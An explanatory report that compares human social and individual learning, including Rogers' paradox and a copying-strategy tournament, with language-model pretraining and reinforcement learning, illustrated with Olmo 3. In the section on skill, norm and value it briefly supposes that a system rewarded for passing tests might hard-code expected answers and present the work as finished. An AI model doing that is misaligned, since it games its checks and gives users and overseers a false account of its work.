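# Reinforcement learning as individual trial and error: can AI outgrow the human culture it inherits?

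## What are social and asocial learning, and which parts of AI training resemble them?

Social learning is learning from what others do, say or have written. Asocial learning, which many researchers call individual learning, is learning by one's own trial and error. Biologists and psychologists use the two terms to study how animals and people acquire behaviour. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how customs and techniques spread and change over generations, have built mathematical models of when each kind of learning is beneficial.

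The same terms fit the training of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train the model to imitate a very large body of human text. They then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, describes a shift of effort towards the later stages of training as the text data for imitation becomes saturated. AI systems that learn more and more from their own successes and failures may outgrow the human culture they began with, in skill and perhaps also in values.

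### Learning to cook a bean

Red kidney beans contain toxins called lectins. Eating four or five raw beans can cause severe stomach ache, vomiting and diarrhoea, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Natural toxins in food* (2023). Soaking the dried beans for at least 12 hours and then boiling them vigorously for at least 10 minutes destroys the toxins. Someone new to the beans can learn this socially, by watching a neighbour cook or asking her, or asocially, by preparing them in some way, eating them and seeing whether illness follows.

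Waiting to see whether a food causes illness is unpleasant, and it teaches less than one might expect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Lectins in food* considered beans so undercooked that half of their lectins remained active, and found a health concern for every age group. It also rates steaming, microwaving and roasting as less effective than boiling at inactivating lectins. A taster who correctly guesses that beans need heat may still fall ill if she roasts them, and may then decide that heat does not help.

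An animal that learns alone must also search all the behaviours open to it, whereas one that learns from its group chooses from a set that others have already filtered, as *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* points out. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, gives the example of mushrooms, where trial and error might kill a forager before she can tell the safe species from the poisonous ones. Humans seem prepared from early in life to learn from others what is edible. In the experiments of *Selective Social Learning of Plant Edibility in 6- and 18-Month-Old Infants*, infants who saw an adult put something in the mouth identified plants as food sources more readily than artefacts.

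Copying a neighbour takes less effort, but the neighbour may be mistaken. Taylor-Davies simulated foragers who could perceive only some of each mushroom's features. In simple environments, learners with poor perception who adjusted their beliefs based on other foragers' guesses survived less well than learners who ignored others, because wrong beliefs led to bad choices later. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) notes that copied knowledge may also be out of date, because the world may have changed since someone discovered it. Copying also can't provide knowledge that nobody has discovered yet.

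Human culture accumulates because people both copy and experiment. Flynn, Turner and Giraldeau (2016), in *Selectivity in social and asocial learning*, say this requires faithful replication, which keeps what earlier people found, and modification, which adds to it. If one cook finds that boiling helps and a later cook finds that soaking first helps more, a child who learns the whole procedure starts with both discoveries without having to make either. Flynn and colleagues gave 176 children, aged three and five, and 52 adults two unfamiliar puzzle boxes, and asked each person whether they wanted to try first or watch first. 74% chose to watch, and watching made the children quicker, but the five-year-olds who preferred to try for themselves were also highly efficient.

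### How a language model learns

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of mostly human text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the token the writer used more likely. A model's inherited prior is the knowledge and behaviour it has from human text before it learns from reward.

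In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and each new token is an action, as described in *DéjàQ* (2026), so the policy is the network itself. In the standard formulation, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

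RL from human feedback, an earlier method, trains a second network on people's judgements of which answers are better and uses that network's scores as the reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced an alternative under the name RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for tasks whose outcome a program can check. The program replaces the second network, and the model earns a reward only if its answer passes the check. In this report, "the grader" means any automated process that scores answers, in training or in testing.

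Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. It is small compared with the leading models of 2026, whose developers disclose far less. Suppose a user asks the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, for a function that takes a list of room bookings and reports whether any two overlap.

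In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) first pretrained this model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. Such text includes many programs that compare time intervals. A model fresh from pretraining will continue a half-written booking function much as programmers tend to, including their usual mistakes, such as treating a booking that ends at ten as a clash with one that starts at ten. Given only the user's request, it may continue with more requests, since one question often follows another on a web page. A shorter stage, midtraining, then supplied 100 billion tokens with a larger share of mathematics, code and worked problems. By the end of the base stages, the model scored 65.8 on HumanEval, a test of short functions like the booking function, but only 2.0 on a set of problems from the programming practice site LeetCode.

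Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. Still predicting tokens, it learns to answer what the user asked, in this case after writing out a long chain of reasoning. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better, and shifts the model's probabilities towards the better one.

The RLVR stage is the only one in which the model learns from its own success or failure. It writes several versions of the booking function, and a program runs each one on test cases, including two bookings that meet at ten. A version that passes every test gets a reward of 1, any other gets 0, and the update makes the passing versions more likely. Nobody shows the model the correct comparison. But if the tests leave out bookings that meet at ten, a version with the wrong comparison gets full reward, and training reinforces the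 mistake. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large RL training system, reports that a good competition problem usually needs between 10 and 100 test cases, and that checking only a sample of them easily lets wrong programs pass.

Ettinger and colleagues scored the model after each of these stages, and again after they had continued the RL run for another 21 days:

| After this stage | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Safety tests |
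|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.8 | 64.8 |
| Preference tuning | 81.9 | 65.3 |
| RL | 83.5 | 68.8 |
| Longer RL | 83.3 | 83.6 |

The base stages took about 47 days and the later stages about nine, including roughly five for the first RL run. Even the longer RL run, which would take a single graphics processor about 4,700 days, used only slightly more than a tenth of the computing time of pretraining. Trial and error raised this model's coding score by less than two points over the earlier stages.

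### Copying a culture, then trying things out

Pretraining resembles a newcomer copying from a whole culture at once, while RLVR resembles trial and error by someone who already has that culture's techniques. Collins and colleagues describe today's language models as having "socially learned" from people, since their training data covers practically everything people have written on the web. They say an AI system might also learn individually, for example by playing against itself, taking physical action or checking its code against a compiler. They then simulate a population of people who learn from such a system while it learns from them.

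Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, explain why the second kind of learning might matter so much. Human cultural evolution produced the data that language models train on, and a fixed body of data limits what a model can learn from it. In their example, an algorithm trained on all human knowledge from before the double-slit experiment could not have predicted its results, which helped to start quantum physics. RL escapes this limit because a system that acts generates new data. But RL amplifies the most rewarding behaviour that a system already produces at least occasionally, so it has nothing to amplify when success is complicated and almost never happens by chance.

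Copying can help a learner succeed often enough to learn from trial and error. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) ran RLVR twice, with the same tasks in the same order, and changed only the starting model. It used only tasks on which both models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, since a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. The model with extra midtraining earned 4.3% more reward during training and wrote answers that were 12% shorter. The advantage is modest and the runs lasted only 20 updates, but the result fits the idea that trial and error builds on what the learner has inherited. Birds may also need to copy first and then practice. In *Environmental harshness does not affect the propensity for social learning*, watching a demonstrator made great tits more likely to approach a feeding puzzle, but they chose the right option no more often than chance.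 The study suggests that they needed more demonstrations, practice of their own, or both.

Cognitive scientists also distinguish learning by observation from learning by action. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, call these System A and System B. They place next-token prediction under A and the RL from human feedback that follows it under B. Systems A and B do not correspond to social and asocial learning. A baby who watches objects fall learns by observation, but not from other people. Praise and punishment work through the learner's own actions, yet they come from other people, and *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups* counts them as a form of social learning that can give rise to norms. Dupoux and colleagues treat imitation as a mixture of A and B, because the learner has to watch a movement and then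 work out how to produce it with a different body.

| | The lesson comes from other people | The lesson comes from the world |
|---|---|---|
| By observation | Watching a neighbour cook; pretraining on human text | Watching objects fall |
| By action | Cooking for guests and noting their faces; RL from human feedback | Tasting the beans; RLVR on code |

RLVR sits in its corner of the table a little uneasily, since people choose the tasks and write the tests.

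### Where the comparison strains

"Individual" is an odd word for learning in RLVR. Each update in the *Priming Base Models* runs used 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, and all 4,096 attempts changed a single set of weights. When a cook learns from a dish that made her ill, only her own cooking improves until someone copies her. A model pools thousands of trials without any copying, so it looks more like a village with one shared memory than a lone forager. The consequences of failure also differ, since a program that fails its tests wastes some computing time, whereas the theory of social learning was developed for learners who could starve or poison themselves.

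Text can record trial and error as well as give advice. A cookbook tells the reader to boil the beans, while a programmer's forum post may record the code someone tried, the error that followed and the change that fixed it. Collins and colleagues trace whatever understanding a language model has back to people's actions and experiments in the world, which people then wrote down. A model that copies such text inherits the results of other people's trial and error, and perhaps some of their methods. Not everyone would call this social learning. *Learning from others is good, with others is better* gives memorising events from a history book as an example of learning alone. *Social behavior mediates the use of social and personal information in wild jays* uses a wider definition that includes learning from another animal's products. This definition suits language models better, since in pretraining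 they encounter people only through what people have produced.

Some of the text that models imitate comes from other models. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a commentary on the release, the post-training of the main versions used outputs from a variety of leading language models. Behaviour that one model learned through reward can therefore become text that another model imitates, in which case what the second model inherits is no longer purely human.

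Social and asocial learning differ in the source of the information, not in the mechanism. *Mind the fish*, a review of zebrafish research, reports the proposal that the two share the same basic processes in animals. In a language model, both kinds of training adjust the same weights.

### Skill, norm and value

A skill is an ability to bring about a result. A norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group follow and expect of one another. Values are dispositions to favour some outcomes and conduct over others, as shown in what a person or system does. A cook who can make beans safe to eat has a skill. When she serves her guests before herself because people in her village do so, she is following a norm. If she throws away a doubtful batch even though nobody could trace an illness to her, that shows something of her values. In the booking function example, writing code that works is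 a skill, leaving the test files alone is a norm among programmers, and telling the user about a fault that the tests miss is evidence of a value.

A system's skill can pass the human level without its values changing. It might find better algorithms than any programmer and still report its faults candidly. The reverse can also happen. A mediocre system rewarded for passing tests might hard-code the expected answers and present the result as finished work. So proving that trial and error can take a system beyond human skill would not show what the system values.

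For example, preference tuning raised Olmo 3's coding score by 6.1 points and its safety score by half a point. The longer RL run raised safety by 14.8 points and did not change the coding score. Safety tests measure how a model behaves on a particular set of prompts, so they reflect conduct more than ability, though they are a narrow measure of values. The cause of the safety gain during RL is also uncertain, because Ettinger and colleagues included general conversation, for which no program can check whether an answer is right.

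## Why might cheap copying leave a population no better off?

A newcomer who copies a neighbour's way of cooking beans saves the effort of working one out. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) described an imaginary species in which copying spreads because it benefits each animal that does it, yet the average animal is no better off than before copying existed. Researchers call this result Rogers' paradox, since one might expect the ability to copy to raise the average.

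The anthropologist Alan Rogers addressed a dispute over how far natural selection constrains culture. Some scholars argued that if customs tended to lower people's fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring they leave, selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture. Many therefore assumed that culture must benefit those who have it. Rogers needed only one possible counterexample to refute this general claim, so he imagined a species called the snerdwump.

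### The snerdwump's choice

Snerdwumps live in an environment that sometimes changes, and only one behaviour suits it at any time. Each snerdwump inherits one of two ways of learning. An individual learner investigates the environment and always finds the right behaviour, which gives it a benefit b, but the time, energy and danger involved reduce its gain by c. A copier adopts the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. It avoids the loss c and gains b if the behaviour still works, but gains nothing if the behaviour is out of date. In each generation the environment changes with probability u, and a change makes all earlier behaviour out of date.

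Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the probability that a copier ends up with the right behaviour. For that to happen, the environment must have stayed the same since the previous generation, which has probability 1 − u, and the animal it copied must have been right. With probability 1 − p that animal was an individual learner, who was certainly right. With probability p it was another copier, who was right with probability q. So

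q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq],

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − u)p).

Rogers derived the same formula by tracing each copied behaviour back to the individual learner who discovered it. The discovery happened τ generations ago with probability p^(τ−1)(1 − p), and the environment has not changed since then with probability (1 − u)^τ. Summing the product of these probabilities over all τ gives q. This derivation makes it clearer why copying gets worse as it spreads. A copied behaviour is two generations old on average when half the population copies, but six generations old when five sixths copy, so the environment has had more chances to change.

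An individual learner gains b − c, whatever the others do. Animals that gain more leave more offspring, so copying spreads as long as a copier's gain, bq, is greater than b − c, and stops when the two are equal. The average gain is then b − c, the same as before there were any copiers.

Suppose that every animal has a baseline fitness of 1, that the right behaviour adds b = 1, that finding it reduces fitness by c = 0.4, and that the environment changes once every ten generations on average (u = 0.1). An individual learner then always has a fitness of 1.6.

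| Share who copy | Copiers who are right | Copier's score | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 83% | 60% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 31% | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Everyone | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first copier scores 1.9, against 1.6 for an individual learner, because everyone it might copy has just investigated the environment. As copying spreads, the population's average rises to a peak of about 1.71, when slightly more than half of its members copy. The average would stay there if copying stopped spreading, but a copier still outscores an individual learner, so copying continues to spread. Each new copier makes the information available to the others a little older. Copying stops spreading when about 83% of the population copies and everyone scores 1.6 again.

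At that point only two thirds of the animals behave correctly, down from all of them when every animal investigated. What the copiers save by not investigating exactly makes up for their mistakes. *Model 18*, a tutorial that simulates Rogers' model, compares copiers to scrounger birds, which follow others to food and add nothing to the flock's supply.

In Rogers' model, the population's average score depends only on what an individual learner can achieve alone, provided that the environment changes at least occasionally. If the environment changed once in a hundred generations instead of once in ten, about 98% of animals would copy, but the average would still be 1.6. If c, the amount that investigating takes off an animal's score, fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the average would rise to 1.8, although fewer animals, about 56%, would copy. If the environment never changed, copiers would take over completely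 and score 2, since nothing they copied would go out of date. If c were less than ub, which is 0.1 with these numbers, copying would never get started.

Rogers assumed the outcome for each type of learner, but a similar pattern can appear in a simulation with a different purpose. In *The forces at hand* (2026), each simulated individual had an inherited trait that set how much it attended to others. Within a population, individuals who attended more tended to have higher fitness (correlation 0.49). When the trait was instead fixed at one level for a whole population, average fitness stayed at 19.7 to 19.8 until everyone relied on others completely, when it fell to 16.8. The population in which the trait evolved freely averaged 19.85, almost the same as the 19.81 of a population that ignored others.

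### What Rogers left out

Rogers accepted that human culture had let people colonise habitats far beyond those of their primate ancestors, so he inferred that his model must be missing some feature that explains culture's success. He suggested several abilities that snerdwumps lack. They don't favour successful animals or useful behaviours when they copy, they don't improve what they have copied, and they can't choose how to learn based on how good the available information is.

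He also thought the model a poor guide to social behaviour, because it assumes that a behaviour's payoff doesn't depend on how many others do the same. That may be true of farming or foraging techniques, but it is rarely true of dealings between people. The argument therefore applies more to skills than to norms.

Some additions to the model do not remove the paradox. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, gave the population overlapping generations, so the young could copy adults of any age, and found that average fitness still depended only on the individual learners. In their view the result is not really paradoxical but conflicts with many researchers' intuitions. They did find a benefit when the right behaviour helped animals survive. The old were then more often right, because many of those who were wrong had died. Copying passed this accumulated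 knowledge on to the young, and in long stable periods the right behaviour became more common than trial and error alone could have made it.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

The best-known resolution is to drop the assumption that each animal can learn in only one way. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) introduced a learner that copies first and turns to trial and error only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory.

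Suppose every snerdwump is a critical learner and can tell, without error or any loss of score, whether a copied behaviour works. Everyone then ends up with the right behaviour, either by copying or by investigating. In nine generations out of ten, the environment has not changed, so copying succeeds with no loss of score. In the tenth, everyone has to investigate, which lowers each score by 0.4. The average score is 1 + 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.96, well above the 1.6 of Rogers' population.

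Critical learners can also invade a population that has settled into Rogers' equilibrium. Copying gives the right behaviour 60% of the time there, so a critical learner investigates only 40% of the time and scores 2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.84, compared with 1.6 for everyone else. As critical learners spread, they leave more right behaviour for the next generation to copy, whereas Rogers' copiers leave less. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), which applies these models to AI systems trained on other systems' output, attributes the gain to checking, which brings in new information about the world.

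Critical learning helps even when trial and error is unreliable. In the simulations of *Model 18*, an investigation finds the right behaviour only half the time, so half of a population of individual learners is wrong in every generation. Critical learners copy first, keep the behaviour if it works, and investigate only if it doesn't. By the tutorial's equations, about 91% of a population of critical learners is right on average. Enquist and colleagues found critical learning to be evolutionarily stable across a wide range of conditions, meaning that no rival strategy could spread once everyone used it. It lost this stability if copying was very inaccurate, if the environment changed very often, or if copying reduced fitness much more than investigating did. In practice, checking whether a behaviour works may also take effort or give the wrong answer, which would reduce the gain.

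A conditional social learner reverses this order, investigating first and copying only if the investigation fails. It always investigates, and on the numbers above investigations never fail, so it would never copy and would score 1.6. It does better when investigation takes little effort but is unreliable, or when copied behaviour is often wrong.

### Building on what one copies

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped to found the study of cultural evolution, argued in 1995 that copying can raise a population's average score if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. One way is cumulative improvement, in which people add to what they copy. The argument so far assumed that they don't. Suppose a cook working from scratch has time to discover only boiling, which adds 1 to her score, while the effort of discovering it subtracts 0.4. Another cook copies boiling without effort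 and uses her time to discover soaking, which adds another 1 and takes the same effort. From a baseline of 1, she scores 1 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.6, which nobody who starts from scratch can reach. The population's average can therefore rise above the score of someone who learns alone, because copying lets individuals learn things they couldn't have learned from scratch.

This may explain why copying has done so much for people and apparently less for other species. Many animals have traditions, but Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out that these mostly consist of behaviour that animals can and do learn on their own. There are few well-documented cases of animal traditions that accumulate improvements. If a tradition contains only what each animal could discover alone, copying mainly saves the effort of discovery, as it does for the snerdwump.

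Another resolution is to give the population more than one problem to solve. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* models individuals with limited cognitive resources who can investigate one problem themselves and copy solutions to the others. In a village, one person might study which mushrooms are safe while another works out how to prepare beans, and each could then copy the other. In this model, both copying and investigation evolved, and average fitness rose. Unlike a pure scrounger, a specialist who copies also produces solutions for others to copy.

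### When neighbours copy neighbours

In Rogers' model, any animal can copy any other. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (*Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, 2010) instead modelled a grid of 6,400 individuals who copied their immediate neighbours and whose offspring settled next to them. This sometimes made the paradox worse, as copying spread through almost the whole population and reduced average fitness below that of individual learners.

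This happened because copiers living beside individual learners got fresh information without having to learn it themselves. They scored higher than those learners, so the copiers' territory kept expanding at its borders. Deep inside that territory, animals copied one another's outdated behaviour and scored very little, but they had no individual learners nearby to compete with. When a mutation produced an individual learner there, its neighbours copied it, outscored it and soon replaced it. In a version where low fitness also reduced survival, some populations died out.

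Local copying raised average fitness above that of individual learners only when investigating greatly reduced fitness and the environment had just ten possible states, so that even a wrong behaviour was often nearly right. The gain disappeared if the young started life with a random behaviour instead of their parent's. Where conditions differed from place to place, conditional learners often did better than critical ones, because a neighbour's behaviour was more likely to be wrong for the copier's location, and critical learners then lost fitness from both copying and investigating. Both strategies still raised average fitness in many of the settings where simple copying had not.

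Rogers's result also depends on his assumption that genes change much more slowly than culture, so that the share of copiers stays almost constant while the environment changes many times. Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, let both change together. The share of copiers could then respond to recent changes in the environment, and average fitness rose even without critical learners. The increase was up to 120% when the right behaviour was worth ten times the baseline fitness, but well under 1% when it was worth a tenth of the baseline.

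In theory, the paradox arises mainly from unselective copying, not from culture in general. Rogers' copiers take whatever behaviour they meet, keep it even if it fails, and add nothing to it. Letting them check or improve what they copy is enough to raise the population's average fitness, even in a changing environment. The review *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* likewise attributes the paradox to oversimplified agents. A 2010 computer tournament between learning strategies also favoured entries that copied often and well. Whether the paradox applies to human culture depends partly on how selectively people copy.

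### 4,800 people in Rogers' world

Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths tested this in *The experimental evolution of human culture* (2022) by letting people make the decisions in simulations much like Rogers'. They recruited 4,800 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and ran 180 simulations. Each simulated population had 40 members and lasted 40 generations, and a different person decided for each member.

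Participants had to say whether a set of 80 dots contained more blue or more yellow. Individual learners saw the dots for one second, which was long enough for more than 95% of answers to be right in pilot tests. Copiers saw only earlier participants' answers. The majority colour switched every ten generations, so the answers of earlier generations became wrong. As in Rogers' model, individual learning carried a penalty, members with higher scores had more offspring, and offspring inherited their parent's way of learning. Each population started with only individual learners, and copying appeared by mutation.

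Morgan and colleagues varied the information that copiers received. In the condition closest to Rogers' model, a copier saw the answer of one random member of the previous generation. In others, copiers saw all 40 answers from that generation, or all 120 from the previous three. In two further conditions, copiers saw the same 40 or 120 answers and could also pay a small fee to see the dots, which made critical learning possible.

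| What copiers saw | Right just after a change | Right after nine more generations |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 29% | 70% |
| 40 answers | 11% | 90% |
| 120 answers | 11% | 89% |
| 40 answers, with the dots for a fee | 19% | 93% |
| 120 answers, with the dots for a fee | 21% | 93% |

The last two rows count only copiers who chose not to look at the dots. Just after a change, copiers in every condition did much worse than chance.

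Seeing more answers helped copiers while the environment was stable but hurt them when it changed, because people strongly favoured the majority. On the curve that Morgan and colleagues fitted to the 40-answer condition, a typical participant followed a majority of only 60% about nine times in ten. In stable periods this removed most errors. But when the colours switched, the answers that had been wrong became right, and few people were left giving them for the next generation to copy. Copiers who saw a single answer had preserved more of these errors, so more of these copiers were right after the change.

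People were selective in some of the ways they should be, according to the theory. When they could pay to see the dots, typical participants did so in only 1 or 2% of decisions in the first generation after a change, when earlier answers still agreed. As that agreement broke down, the figure rose to a peak of 15% for those who saw 40 answers and a later peak of 11% for those who saw 120. Participants who could compare three generations also noticed when a minority answer was becoming more common. Two generations after a change, they went against the overall majority more than a fifth of the time, compared with about 4% in stable periods.

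Participants still checked far less than a critical learner in Enquist and colleagues' model, who always knows when a copied behaviour has failed. They got no feedback on their answers, so their only sign that something had changed was disagreement among their predecessors, which came a generation late. About 40% never paid to look at the dots, while 10% did so most of the times they could.

The option to check nevertheless made copying more robust. After a change, the share of copiers fell by 46 percentage points in populations that saw 40 answers, and by 34 points in those that could also pay to see the dots. Copiers also recovered faster with the option: one generation after the first failure, their accuracy had risen by 25 points, compared with 7 points without it.

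Outside the laboratory, people can often see whose beans made the guests ill and copy someone else, and they can improve a recipe as well as follow it. Participants in the experiment could do neither, because they could not see anyone's score and could only choose between two colours. Morgan and colleagues note that payoffs are often hidden or slow to appear in real life too, in which case people may have little to guide them except what the majority does.

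## When does copying beat trial and error?

People and animals often know several ways to do something, and use the one that has worked best for them. Rogers' model leaves this out, because each of its animals has only one behaviour. When demonstrators have already chosen the best of several behaviours, copying can beat trial and error even if the learner picks whom to copy at random. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) drew this conclusion from a computer tournament in which entrants wrote rules for when to copy and when to experiment.

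### A slot machine with a hundred arms

A bandit problem is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The player faces a machine with many arms, each with its own payoff, and learns what an arm pays by trying it. But each pull of an unknown arm uses up a turn that could have gone to the best arm found so far. In a restless bandit the payoffs also change over time, so old knowledge becomes unreliable. Restless bandits are extremely hard to solve mathematically, which made them a challenge for the entrants.

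The tournament's bandit had 100 arms, each standing for a behaviour. The organisers drew the payoffs from an exponential distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones. Each payoff had a fixed probability of changing in every round. In the first stage this was 1%, so a payoff lasted 100 rounds on average, twice the agents' expected lifespan.

Each simulation had 100 agents, which began life knowing no behaviours. In every round an agent made one of three moves:

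- Innovate stood for trial and error. It gave the agent the exact payoff of one behaviour, picked at random from those it did not yet know.
- Observe stood for copying. It showed the agent what one or more randomly chosen others were doing in that round, with a rough estimate of the payoff. It sometimes gave the wrong behaviour, and it added nothing if the agent already knew the behaviour.
- Exploit meant performing a known behaviour and receiving its payoff.

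Agents gained payoffs only by exploiting, so they gained nothing in the rounds they spent learning. Innovating took no longer than observing, whereas in Rogers' model individual learning carried an extra penalty.

In each round, every agent had a one-in-fifty chance of dying, and a newborn replaced each agent that died. An agent's chance of being the parent was proportional to its average payoff per round of life. Offspring used their parent's strategy, except for a few mutants that received another strategy from the same simulation. A run lasted 10,000 rounds, and a strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500.

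These rules put slow learners at a disadvantage. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of an Evolutionary Social-Learning Game* (Carr, Raboin and colleagues, 2012), an independent study of the tournament's game, compares two agents. The first innovates once, finds a behaviour worth 3 and exploits it for life. The second spends three rounds learning and then exploits a behaviour worth 8. After four rounds the quick agent has averaged 2.25 per round and the slow one 2. The slow agent moves ahead in the fifth round, but only the quick agent had a chance of reproducing in the second and third.

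The tournament attracted 104 entries, mostly from academics, although two school pupils wrote the one that finished tenth. In the first stage, every strategy met every other, taking turns to invade a population that used the rival strategy. Each pair met in 20 simulations, according to *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011). The ten best strategies then competed together in 14,000 simulations covering 280 combinations of conditions, and in another 1,000 with conditions chosen at random. The ranking was the same in both sets of simulations.

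### How the winner decided what to do

A program called discountmachine won both stages. Science News describes its creators, Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, as graduate students at Queen's University in Canada.

The program first estimated p, the probability that a payoff changes in any one round. It then revalued each behaviour it knew. If it had learned i rounds ago that a behaviour paid w, and the average behaviour paid m, it expected the behaviour now to pay

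w(1 − p)^i + m[1 − (1 − p)^i].

Here (1 − p)^i is the probability that the payoff has stayed the same for i rounds. If it has changed, the average is the best guess. Suppose that a behaviour paid 10 when the agent learned it ten rounds ago, and that the average is 3. The behaviour's expected payoff is now 9.3 if payoffs change with probability 1% per round, but only 5.4 if the probability is 10%. The runner-up, intergeneration, used the same formula. Discountmachine also gave older copied information even less weight, especially where payoffs changed often.

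discountmachine then compared the reward it could expect from exploiting immediately with the reward it could expect from learning first, giving less weight to later rounds. No other finalist made this comparison, and none spread its learning as evenly over an agent's life. When it chose to learn, it almost always observed other agents.

Good strategies spent few rounds learning and timed them well. The finalists started learning more within three rounds of a fall in average payoffs, which suggested that the environment had changed. When payoffs changed more often, all the finalists learned more, but the best of them limited their learning so that they still had time to use what they had learned.

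The entries ranked first, second, fourth and sixth copied in at least 95% of their learning moves, and all ten finalists copied in at least half. Across all 104 entries, the proportion of learning moves spent copying was one of the two strongest predictors of the first-stage score. The other was an erratic delay before the first exploit, which lowered the score. When the organisers rewrote discountmachine to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. The rewritten version could establish itself against the original only when each payoff had a 50% chance of changing in every round.

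### Why copying a random neighbour works

In the first stage of the tournament, 53% of Observe moves taught an agent no new behaviour, usually because it already knew what it saw. Rendell explains that copying still succeeded because agents that exploit perform the best behaviour they know, so anyone who copies them benefits from that choice.

Suppose there are four ways to prepare beans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 10 to the cook. A newcomer who tries one at random gets 4 on average. Now suppose each villager has tried two of the four at random and kept the better one. The better methods in the six possible pairs are worth 2, 3, 3, 10, 10 and 10, so a newcomer who copies a random villager gets about 6.3 on average. If each villager has tried three methods, the average rises to 8.25. The newcomer doesn't need to know who cooks well or why the method works.

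For the tournament's exponential payoffs, the best of k behaviours has an expected payoff of m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), where m is the average payoff. A demonstrator who performs the best of two known behaviours therefore gets 1.5 times the average payoff, on average, and one who performs the best of five gets about 2.3 times. The organisers tested this explanation in simulations where copiers could not benefit from the demonstrators' choices, and copying did badly.

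This also explains why copying worked despite so much error. The finalists' ranking hardly changed when Observe often returned the wrong behaviour or a badly wrong payoff, and strategies that copied heavily still did well when Observe gave no information about payoffs.

However, trial and error was at a disadvantage in this game. Each Innovate move drew a behaviour at random, and most behaviours had low payoffs, whereas a cook who experiments can start from a recipe that nearly works. The evolutionary ecologist Richard McElreath also told Science News that the tournament defined social learning differently from earlier studies, so its result may not conflict with theirs.

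### When nobody innovates

Copiers need a source of new behaviours. Mistakes were one source in the tournament, since an agent that miscopied could stumble on a behaviour nobody was using. When the organisers removed these mistakes, strategies that only copied could no longer maintain high payoffs in a population of their own. Discountmachine still won without copying mistakes as long as some of its rivals innovated. Rendell and colleagues found that knowledge shrinks to almost nothing in a population that only copies and never makes mistakes.

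The better a strategy did in competition, the lower the average payoff tended to be in a population that used only that strategy. Similarly, copying in Rogers' model spreads without helping the population. Skill in copying made some difference to payoffs. More copying was weakly associated with higher average payoffs when the finalists competed together (correlation 0.16), but strongly associated with lower ones among poor strategies (−0.71).

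Copying also preserved knowledge that no agent was using. Once more than about 70% of learning was copying, the finalists' populations usually knew all 100 behaviours between them, although most agents performed only one or two. Knowledge could survive for hundreds of generations. This helps when payoffs change, provided that an agent still knows a behaviour that now has a high payoff.

Sometimes no agent innovates. In another example from Carr and colleagues, every agent performs a behaviour that has a payoff of 9. That payoff falls to 1, while the payoff of a behaviour none of them knows has risen to 8. Since nobody innovates, they all remain at 1. Carr and colleagues also computed strategies that do nearly as well as possible against copies of themselves. These strategies mostly exploited known behaviours but switched quickly to innovation after such a shock.

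A mixed strategy can also displace pure copiers where people improve what they copy. Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, model solutions that improve step by step, as when the cook who copied boiling went on to discover soaking. A population that only copies does as badly here as in Rogers' model. An "individual refiner" copies first and then always tries to improve the result. In the simplest version of the model, it gains as much as a copier and an individual learner combined, so it can invade a population of pure copiers whenever individual learning is worth the effort.

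Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a second tournament, with 51 entries, to test improvement. It added a fourth move, Refine, which raised the payoff of a behaviour the agent already knew, and agents who copied that behaviour received the improved version. Refining was generally a poor choice, because the refiner gave up income while others could copy the result. The best entries refined only when the likely gain exceeded the income they lost.

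Miu and colleagues then compared these selective refiners with a blind copier, which observed once and exploited for the rest of its life. The refiners did better while behaviours were crude, but the blind copier did better once behaviours were highly refined, because nearly anything it saw was good. Cownden and Lillicrap won again, with a program that stopped refining when it estimated that the behaviours around it were already refined. Blind copying therefore works best once others have built up a culture, which a population of blind copiers could not have done.

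### Tweaks and leaps in real code

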